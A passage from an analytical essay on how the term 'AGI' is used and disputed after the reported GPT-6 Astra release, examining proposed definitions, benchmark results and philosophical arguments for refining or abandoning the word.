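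In late August, TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* reported that the Nvidia CEO was still limiting his claim to "many tasks". On the Monday after Astra's release, he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived", which Revell (2026) put in the headline of *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration of the year, and reported that the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. As AGI Society pointed out, neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, test or threshold, so the public couldn't tell why Huang had dropped "for many tasks". Astra may have impressed him, but both men's companies also stood to gain, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and Nvidia sells the chips that train OpenAI's models.

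News about other systems made the claim harder to interpret. Within days, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalized and verified it. Someone who saw both stories could easily have credited Astra with finding the proof.

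### What the critics were answering

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is probably right that such things exist, but Brockman hadn't claimed that Astra could do everything. Failing at one of them would mean that Astra doesn't meet the strictest definitions of AGI, but it could still meet most of the others.

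Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. The Charter's definition depends on a value judgment about which work counts, as one would expect if intelligence is a thick concept. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. She does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But that is an equally good reason not to deny that Astra is an AGI.

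Other critics had a particular ability in mind. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Brockman could accept both criticisms and still believe this is the AGI era. A newspaper reader would see experts disagreeing about whether AGI had arrived, when much of the disagreement was about what a system must do to count as AGI.

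### Speakers who reject the word

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began 2025 confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. By the summer he was saying that the question of what AGI is mostly doesn't matter, because people define it differently and "the same person often will define it differently", according to AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025). That August, when CNBC asked whether GPT-5 had brought AGI closer, he said AGI was "not a super useful term".

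Shortly before Astra's release, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said declaring it would have no significance. In the same conversation, he said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Someone can consistently believe that AGI is a poor term and that current systems fit many of its meanings. But the public heard OpenAI's chief executive call AGI irrelevant and then its president welcome everyone to the AGI era.

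The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects instead to the "G". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialized, so "general" is the wrong word for the human level. People seem general to themselves partly because they never notice the problems they couldn't begin to solve. For example, ten pixels, each black or white, can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pictures. The number of ways to sort those pictures into two labeled piles is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Almost none of these ways follow a pattern that a person could learn, and real eyes take in far more than ten pixels.

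In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every possible problem. LeCun answered that their disagreement was largely about vocabulary. But to the public, "there is no such thing as general intelligence" sounds like a prediction that machines will never match people, although LeCun expects that they eventually will.

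### Experiments on names and definitions

A system's name can affect what people think of it. In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues published two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, of software that makes or supports decisions. They called the software different things, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it.

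Langer and colleagues did not test "AGI", so their results don't show whether that word would make people more impressed, frightened or skeptical. Researchers could test this with the same method, by giving everyone an identical description of Astra but calling it "an AGI" for some people and "an advanced AI system" for others, then asking whether it is conscious or could do their job. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other thought it was conscious, about 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

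In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. The survey doesn't show that the word "AGI" contributed to this belief, but someone who already holds it could easily hear "AGI has arrived" as an announcement about machine consciousness.

A survey could check Brockman's prediction about most people's threshold for AGI. Suppose 40% of people require only that a machine converse and solve problems in many fields, 30% also require it to do most paid work, and 30% require it to be conscious. A system that met only the first requirement would satisfy 40% of people. If it also did most paid work, it would satisfy 70%, but the rest might never accept it.

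People don't always use a published definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of more than 90%. David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers who read sentences from the panel's reports tended to give lower figures, even when they could look up the official meanings. Their estimates were closer to those meanings when the sentences included the numbers. If people treat "AGI" the same way, a definition in OpenAI's Charter won't help someone much if they read only a headline. Brockman would have been clearer if he had said "AGI, by which I mean…" at the briefing.

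### Vivid words and exact phrases

There is still a reasonable case for keeping a loose term for public use. Toner, who wants to retire "AGI", says people mainly use it to predict that AI will change things fundamentally or to say that AI can still get much better. Neither message requires defining AGI by a list of ten mental abilities. A parent who hears that AGI may arrive within a few years learns that some experts expect a big change soon, and can then ask what it might mean for a child's career.

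More exact language can also fail. Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who complains that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people interpret them in very different ways. If a job consists of 1,000 tasks, one person may take "virtually all" to mean that a machine can do 999 of them, and another that it can do 900. That leaves either one task or 100 for a human, which could determine whether someone keeps the job.

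Toner suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world should describe vivid, concrete milestones. Her examples include the death of all humans, space probes traveling at nearly the speed of light, and a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic statistics because she thinks the statistics might not show even a huge transformation. Tenfold annual growth would be hard to misunderstand, since energy output would be 1,000 times higher after three years.

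These examples are too extreme for many of the conversations where people now say "AGI". Someone who expects AI to replace most accountants but not to launch starships can't use them. They may also make a listener dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. And they describe what might happen to the world, so they don't help anyone decide what to think of Astra.

A phrase can be both vivid and fairly exact. "It could do any desk job that a new employee can learn in a month" is easy to picture, and an employer could test the claim. Listeners can also tell that it leaves out a lot, including scientific discovery and physical work.

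A short, dramatic term can work for the public, as weather warnings show. In the United States, the National Weather Service calls a thunderstorm "severe" if it has winds of at least 58 miles per hour or hail at least an inch across. Most people don't know these numbers, and they don't need to, because the agency applies them before it issues a warning. But anyone can call a system an AGI, and the listener doesn't know what standard the speaker applied, if any.

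### Claiming success or denying it later

Brockman suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with Astra. OpenAI can say that he announced it if Astra proves to be a turning point. If the model disappoints, the company can say that he called AGI fuzzy, said "might" and declined to formally declare it. He may have been unsure, and models of strategic vagueness don't show that any particular speaker is being evasive. But whether he was unsure or evasive, it would be hard to hold him to the claim.

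*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI helps keep interest in it alive. The paper defines "deep hype" as long-term promises to transform civilization that nobody can check yet. When a technology's uses are vague, its promoters can change the promise after a disappointment. Promoters of a narrow product such as insulin have less room to do this, because doctors can measure whether it controls a patient's blood sugar.

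The paper makes a theoretical argument based on statements by leading figures in AI, and does not measure how audiences respond. Its account also fits promises about the distant future better than it fits Astra, which people can use and test now. Anyone can check whether Astra fills out a tax return correctly, but they can't check whether that and everything else it does make it an AGI.

Critics can exploit the same vagueness. Without a fixed definition, those who don't want to admit that AGI has arrived can always find another task that the latest model fails. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old would be fairer to both sides if he listed the tasks before anyone tested the model. Reporters could likewise ask executives which failure by Astra would make them withdraw their claim.

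## Revising the concept by giving it a better definition

Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia could announce AGI in 2026 without naming a test because no test was generally accepted. Some researchers have tried to fix this by defining the term better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. In 1950 he proposed four criteria for judging the result.

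### Carnap's four tests

Carnap's example was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, for cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills all their lives. They had found that these animals have much more in common than animals that merely live in water, so *Piscis* let them make more general statements. Carnap didn't think they had discovered what people really meant by "fish".

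In Carnap's view, a good explication is similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most uses. It is exact, with explicit rules for applying it, and fruitful, meaning that it supports many general statements, such as scientific laws. It is also as simple as the other three requirements allow. These requirements can conflict, and replacing *fish* with *Piscis* sacrificed some similarity for fruitfulness. An explication can also become outdated. Many biologists now classify animals by ancestry, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so *Piscis* does not include all the descendants of its members' common ancestor.

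Carnap noted that scientists can also replace a yes-or-no concept with a scale, as they did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. The best-known definitions of AGI do something similar. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind sort systems into levels, Hendrycks and colleagues give each system a percentage, and Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns.

### Would a person pass?

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes many of them is not very similar to the old concept.

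DeepMind's scale starts at Level 0, which means no AI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The same levels apply separately to narrow and general systems, which keeps the old contrast between AGI and chess programs. In its version of the scale, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classifies Deep Blue as a Virtuoso narrow AI and lists Virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved.

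People do worse when the comparison is with skilled adults. A good nurse who has never programmed, translated Korean or drafted a contract would be far below the median of people who do these things for a living. On a broad enough list of tasks, she would probably rate only as Emerging. A Competent AGI would therefore be more versatile than almost any individual. This doesn't refute the levels, which Morris and colleagues designed for machines.

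The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has a similar problem. They say that a score of 100% means mastering everything on the test, which is more than a college degree guarantees. A historian with no ear for music could lose two points for rhythm and musical judgment. A blind lawyer would lose all ten points for visual processing and so could score at most 90%, although few people would doubt that the lawyer has general intelligence. An AI that forgets everything overnight has the same maximum score.

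Chollet's definition is the easiest for people to meet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", a standard people meet almost by definition. But taken literally, "any skill" includes riding a bicycle, while the ARC tests cover only puzzles and games on a screen.

### How exact are the definitions?

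The DeepMind levels set precise percentiles but don't specify how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a system's percentiles on ten tasks are 99, 99, 99, 97, 95, 92, 60, 52, 30 and 10. If "most tasks" means six out of ten, the system is an Expert, because it reaches at least the 92nd percentile on six. If it means eight, the system is only Competent, and if it means nine, the system is only Emerging.

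Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that the levels also leave open which tasks should count and how to sample them. DeepMind has started to address this. Burnell and colleagues describe the levels as a first step and propose a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. They announced the taxonomy in March 2026, more than two years after the levels came out, and launched a public competition to build tests of these abilities.

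Hendrycks and colleagues are much more specific. The table gives their published scores, with an example of a task for each ability.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
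| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that fits a list of constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
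| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has smaller parts that are scored separately. For example, drawing circles with a mouse is worth one point and all of calculus is worth two. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

The battery is a list of tasks to grade by hand, not a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a strength, because graders can use the best tests available and reword questions that a developer may have trained on. But two careful graders can publish different scores. If one were a point more generous on each of the ten abilities, their totals would differ by ten points, a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

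Chollet gave the most mathematical definition of the three. Simplified, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet defined the quantities on the right using the lengths of the shortest programs that do certain things. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the result exactly, and researchers use the ARC tests instead. In the early versions, a solver sees a few colored grids before and after a hidden change and must apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with unfamiliar games.

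The number of actions in a game is a good measure of experience with that game. The designers try to equalize prior knowledge by using only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting. But they can't measure how much a model's training helped it, so the number of actions covers only part of the formula's denominator.

### What can researchers learn from them?

A definition can be exact but useless. For example, you could define AGI as a system that scores exactly 73 on a particular test, but you would learn little else about a system from knowing that it met this definition.

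The ten-part battery is fairly fruitful because it separates abilities that can be confused in a single test. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, and for unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They expect long texts to fail as a substitute for memory when a job requires weeks of accumulated context, a prediction that researchers can test.

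The total score is less useful than the profile of ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions their use of a plain average, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for memory storage. If it gained one point for storage, the plain average would rise from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean would jump from zero to about 49%. A single very low score therefore has little effect on the plain average but largely determines the geometric mean. Reynolds would change the weights instead. Publishing all ten scores avoids having to choose how to combine them, but is less simple than reporting one total.

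Chollet's definition led to a clear prediction that proved wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models eventually solved. Instead, once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Carnap would probably have counted the failed prediction in the definition's favor, since a vaguer idea of intelligence would not have produced a prediction that anyone could refute.

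The ARC tests have been much less useful for judging how far away AGI is. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* reports scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Despite these scores, ARC Prize says that AI is not close to AGI, which suggests that neither test measures the whole distance. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only "a very specific part of AGI", and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

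### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Carnap's tests apply to a concept with a stated purpose, but people rarely state one for AGI. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes a definition may serve: settling whether a system is an AGI (adjudication), giving people a shared vocabulary (coordination), supporting predictions (forecasting), and triggering precautions in time (early warning).

The best definition for one purpose may be bad for another. Suppose missing a dangerous system would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Precautions would then make sense once the chance that a system is dangerous exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. A judge deciding a contract dispute, where either mistake would be equally bad, should wait until the chance that the system qualifies as AGI exceeds 50%. It could therefore be right to draw the line in different places for the two decisions, even with the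 same evidence.

Aguilera Briones chose adjudication and built a framework for it using design science, a research method for creating and evaluating tools. The framework rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria:

| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
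| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| The ten-ability battery | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet and the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A definition can do well on the autonomy criterion without requiring autonomy, as long as it makes clear whether an AGI must set its own goals or may simply respond to instructions. The ARC tests do less well on stability because a score on one version can't be compared directly with a score on the next.

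A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not score these facts, since a definition isn't wrong just because its author has something to gain. DeepMind, for example, wrote the levels and has an interest in where its own models rank. The psychological theory behind the ten-ability battery is older than the dispute over AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt it to machines.

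The framework is good at exposing hidden choices. Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. That claim can hold if the person making it gets to choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but across all ten abilities, and GPT-5 fails by that standard. Both sides can use the phrase "well-educated adult" without noticing that they disagree.

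The ratings are less convincing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and says that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. Walsh, for instance, would probably not rate the ARC tests high for breadth. Two raters who used each mark as often as Aguilera Briones does, but assigned them at random, would agree on about ten of the 25 ratings, so a test would have to find much more agreement than that to support the ratings. Aguilera Briones also wrote the definition in the top row, as a reconstruction of what people commonly say, which makes it easier for that definition to get low marks.

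Even if the ratings are right, they aren't enough to determine which definition to choose. The ten-ability battery and the ARC tests have identical ratings, although the battery gives a system credit for knowing history and the ARC tests are designed to make such knowledge irrelevant.

### Several verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

AGI Society compared Astra's results with researchers' proposed tests for general intelligence and concluded that none of these tests is generally accepted. The tests include Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain; and the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For some tests, including the first two, AGI Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The table combines parts of that comparison with other verdicts.

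| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 with standard software | 62.7% | Falls short of what ARC Prize expects of an AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3 with saved reasoning | 99.9% | Passes, but ARC Prize does not call it an AGI |
| Imitation game and Lovelace Test | Results from earlier models | Open |
| OpenAI's Charter | About 21% of freelance projects | Probably not an AGI |
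| Forrester's definition | Forrester's own assessment | An AGI, but "barely competent" |

Saving Astra's reasoning between steps affected its ARC-AGI-3 score more than changing its reasoning level did. With saved reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, including the one with no extra reasoning. With the standard software, which kept only the notes Astra wrote, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

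OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its announcement. ARC Prize reports both scores because the score with the standard software allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software.

"As efficiently as a human" is also ambiguous, because efficiency can be measured in experience or in money. With saved reasoning and at its highest setting, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, so it was more efficient than people in its use of experience. It was probably not more efficient in its use of money. Testing it at that setting cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have covered about 1,360 attempts.

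Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that Astra meets a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Forrester deserves some credit for committing to a definition before Astra existed. But the same firm wrote the definition, applied it and sells advice on what companies should do next. Aguilera Briones's audit would record facts like these.

### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

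Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such disagreements are unavoidable. In Majumdar's framework, calling a system an AGI means nothing until you specify a family of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The system must then satisfy nine conditions. The simplest is breadth:

P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The system must reach the pass mark *θ* on all but a small share *δ* of the tasks. If *δ* is 0.1, it can fail up to one task in ten. Other conditions concern learning, transferring skills to new tasks and judging its own chances of success.

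According to the main theorem, a system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. To prove it, Majumdar takes a system that is better at one task than at another and puts each task in a mix of its own. If the pass mark lies between the system's two scores, it passes on one mix and fails on the other. The argument works for breadth, although the proof doesn't cover conditions such as transfer. But the result is weak, because the same reasoning would give a chess program breadth if the only task were chess. The theorem doesn't establish whether two broad, sensible mixes of tasks would ever give different results.

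Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can turn a pass into a fail, but the proof requires a change larger than *δ*. Suppose a system is allowed to fail 10% of its tasks and currently fails none. It still passes if 5% of the tasks are replaced with impossible ones. If it already fails 9%, replacing just over 1% is enough to make it fail. Small changes therefore matter for borderline systems, as they do with any pass mark. A theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Its condition allows performance to drop on a small share of tasks when somebody alters them, but the proof works only if that share is zero.

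Majumdar's boldest claim is that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can examine every possible program and always tell correctly whether it behaves in a certain way. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar applies it to systems with limited budgets without showing that it still holds. If there is a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester can run the system on each task. If the list is too long, a random sample gives a good estimate. A system that passes 300 randomly chosen tasks very probably fails no more than about 1% of the full list.

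Majumdar is still right that generality is relative to a set of tasks, but goes too far in calling forecasts of AGI "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. People can often tell roughly which tasks a speaker means, just as they know without being told that a car's speed is measured relative to the road. Some claims also hold for every reasonable choice of tasks, such as the claim that a spam filter isn't an AGI.

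One possible escape is to include every task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes progress as better expected performance on all computable tasks, or on another very broad set. It uses a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

*Υ* = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the system's expected score on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. This removes the need to choose tasks, but program length depends on the programming language, so the score does too. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived choice of language can give even an unintelligent system nearly the highest possible score. Still, a company would find it harder to exploit the choice of language than to pick favorable benchmarks.

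### Does a new definition change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept may not answer the question people were asking. He compared offering such a replacement to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

The same can happen with AGI. A translator who asks whether AGI will take her job learns little from hearing that GPT-5 scored 57%, because that score isn't meant to predict automation. The score also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether machines are conscious.

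Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many purposes, but that scientists need a microtome for some jobs, a machine that cuts very thin slices for a microscope. This is a good reply when the new tool does the job somebody wanted done. If the translator had asked what today's models still can't do, the ten scores would have answered her better than any everyday use of "AGI" could.

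In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that a topic can stay the same when what a word covers changes. People arguing about marriage in 1950 were discussing the same topic as people arguing about it today, although many countries now let couples marry who could not then. By this standard, the DeepMind levels and the ten-ability battery probably stay on the topic of AGI, since both measure broad ability in comparison with people, while a definition based only on profit would change the topic.

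Strawson's objection is also weaker for "AGI" than for words like "mind" or "freedom", because researchers invented the term and never agreed on one meaning. Any exact definition will change the subject for some people who use the term, but that does little harm if whoever proposes the definition says which question they are answering.

### Who controls what the word means?

Cappelen worries that nobody controls what words mean. He thinks a word's meaning depends on its history, on how experts and the wider community use it, and on facts about the world that speakers may not know. Researchers who publish a definition can't make anyone else follow it.

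The history of the word "fish" supports him. In 1818 a New York inspector of fish oil took a merchant named Samuel Judd to court for refusing to pay an inspection fee on whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish. Zoologists had the better concept, but the jury didn't use it and sided with the inspector. Lawmakers soon rewrote the law so that it no longer covered whale oil.

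Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in October 2025, partly to stop people from changing the criteria. Less than a year later, Brockman and Huang announced AGI without mentioning that definition, and Forrester used its own. Cappelen would expect this, although a year is a short time for a word's meaning to change, and the meaning of "fish" took far longer to change.

The philosopher Mark Pinder has suggested the more modest goal of deciding what a word will mean in a particular paper, even if it keeps its usual meaning everywhere else. This works well for AGI within limits. A reader of the ten-ability paper knows what an "AGI score" is, and the parties to a contract can define AGI for themselves. But when a headline repeats the word without the definition, readers may not know which meaning is intended.

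Some institutions have more control over definitions than others. Aguilera Briones worries about countries that have to use definitions written elsewhere, and notes that 19 Latin American countries receive about 1.1% of global AI investment but produce about 6.6% of global economic output. Such countries may not be able to set a global standard, but they could employ people who can check one, challenge it and refuse to adopt changes to it. That would give them some control over what "AGI" means in their own laws, though not in ordinary speech.

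Another solution is to give the new concept its own name, as Carnap did with *Piscis*. Zoologists could then use it without changing how other people used the word "fish". Hendrycks and colleagues could likewise have called their result a "cognitive profile score". That name would have attracted far less attention, but it would have avoided confusion with what Brockman meant by AGI.

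## Abandoning the term and replacing it

Researchers who publish a new definition of AGI can't make anyone else use it, so some critics would rather abandon the term, though they object to different things. Toner wants people to stop using the word. A group of 16 researchers wants their colleagues to stop treating AGI as the main goal of AI research, whatever anyone calls it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor denies that "general intelligence" refers to anything real.

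Someone can accept any one of these proposals without the others. Atheists think "god" names nothing, but they need the word to say so. A laboratory could stop aiming at AGI and still use the term for what its competitors are trying to build. People can also stop using a name for something real, as they do when everyone forgets a dead person.

### The general case against a word

Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, argues that people should give up the words "democracy" and "democratic" because they could discuss voting rules and collective decisions more clearly without them.

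Cappelen describes four possible complaints about a word. It may not pick out what its users, on reflection, want to talk about. It may cause verbal disputes, in which people seem to disagree only because they use the word differently. It may have bad effects, as slurs do. Finally, better words may be available. When all four complaints are justified, he calls the case for abandoning the word a "Perfect Argument", though he adds that no argument is really perfect.

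"AGI" clearly causes verbal disputes, but mismatch is harder to establish. Cappelen's test for mismatch is to tell people what a word covers and ask whether that is what they want to talk about. A translator worried about her job would say no if "AGI" meant a score on ten mental abilities, and probably yes if it meant outperforming people at most paid work. Nobody can run the test properly without first settling what "AGI" covers. The term's bad effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them well.

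Cappelen's critics think he is too quick to abandon words. Kazankov, in a dissertation on the ethics of concepts, argues that a mismatch justifies abandoning a term only under "relatively demanding conditions", and would keep "democracy". *Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) defends using the word in academic work.

Cappelen argues that repeated, incompatible attempts to improve a word are a reason to drop it, because each side could use its own word for what it means. Anyone who insists on keeping the old word may mainly want its associations. This argument fits "AGI" better than it fits most words. DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability battery and Chollet's learning efficiency are incompatible attempts to improve the term, and each would be easier to discuss under its own name.

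He also rejects the defense that the things a word covers need only a family resemblance, because resemblances are too easy to find. A cluster concept with a list of weighted features meets this objection, but the people who use "AGI" have never agreed on a list.

### Barring the word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a practical way to test whether a disagreement is only about language. It starts with William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes around the squirrel if "going around" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they no longer disagree.

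Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about. The sentence has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that both sides would accept the original claim if they agreed the sentence was true, and reject it if they agreed the sentence was false. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer also disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife, so their dispute is about facts. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find no such sentence. The test can fail for a very basic word such as "good", because there may be no other way to state the disagreement. "AGI" is not that basic, since everyone who defines it uses other words.

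The table applies the test to the dispute over GPT-6 Astra between Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who thinks AGI is here, and three of the critics who responded.

| Claim about Astra without the word "AGI" | Do the two sides still disagree? |
|---|---|
| It solves mathematics problems that very few people can solve | No |
| It completes only about a fifth of freelance projects to a professional standard | No |
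| It fails at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do (Walsh) | Probably not, since Brockman never said it could do everything |
| It needed far more reading than a person does (Bach) | Probably not |
| It lacks a creative spark (Goertzel) | Probably |

Only the disagreement about creativity clearly has a chance of surviving if the term is dropped, and it is only part of the dispute. If Goertzel decided that Astra was creative, he might agree that it was an AGI. But if Brockman decided that it wasn't creative, he could still point to all the work it does and say that the AGI era had begun. The dispute therefore seems to be mostly verbal.

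"Creative spark" may hide another verbal dispute, so Chalmers would bar that phrase too. Goertzel could then say what result would change his mind. If he thinks Astra's work on prime numbers was only a faster version of what mathematicians already do, he could describe a result that would be more than that, and both sides could wait to see whether a model produces it.

Barring the term also makes a claim somewhat less dramatic. Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues' statement that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence." Restated without "general intelligence," this could mean that machines now solve problems in many fields, which few people deny, or that we share the world with another kind of mind, which many dispute.

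Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. In a contract or a criminal trial, a great deal can depend on what a word covers. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, couldn't settle their AGI clause by agreeing to stop saying "AGI", so they had to change the contract.

### Giving up the goal

In the position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues worry less about the word than about what researchers aim for. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

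| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | News stories repeat claims about AGI without asking what they mean |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider scene |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter | They propose a "universal" measure of intelligence without asking which abilities are worth having |
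| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt | Researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | They call a system general without choosing among at least eight meanings of the word |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and outside experts have little say | Companies say AI will replace experts, and journalists repeat it without asking any |

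"Generality debt" is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for their future selves by taking shortcuts. If a company sells a system as able to do anything, engineers can't easily test it under normal operating conditions, because nobody has said what those are.

The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals and that the field pursue many goals by many methods. Computing power, for example, could go to a wider range of projects. The paper also recommends that more kinds of people help choose the goals.

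Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreement about a term can be useful. They cite the view that disagreement about "privacy" lets the concept adapt to new technology, and they say much the same about "fairness". They see disagreement about AGI as a sign that people have conflicting values, which they want researchers to discuss openly. Cappelen is much less patient with such disagreement. When people have argued about a word for decades, he suspects that the question is very hard, that they are talking past one another, or that the word means nothing.

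Some researchers would keep AGI as the goal but define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one large vision to unite the field, and such a vision conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that no definition can remove the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality", which let promoters and alarmists read what they want into AGI. If the field must have one overarching goal, they argue, it should be to support and benefit human beings. They admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

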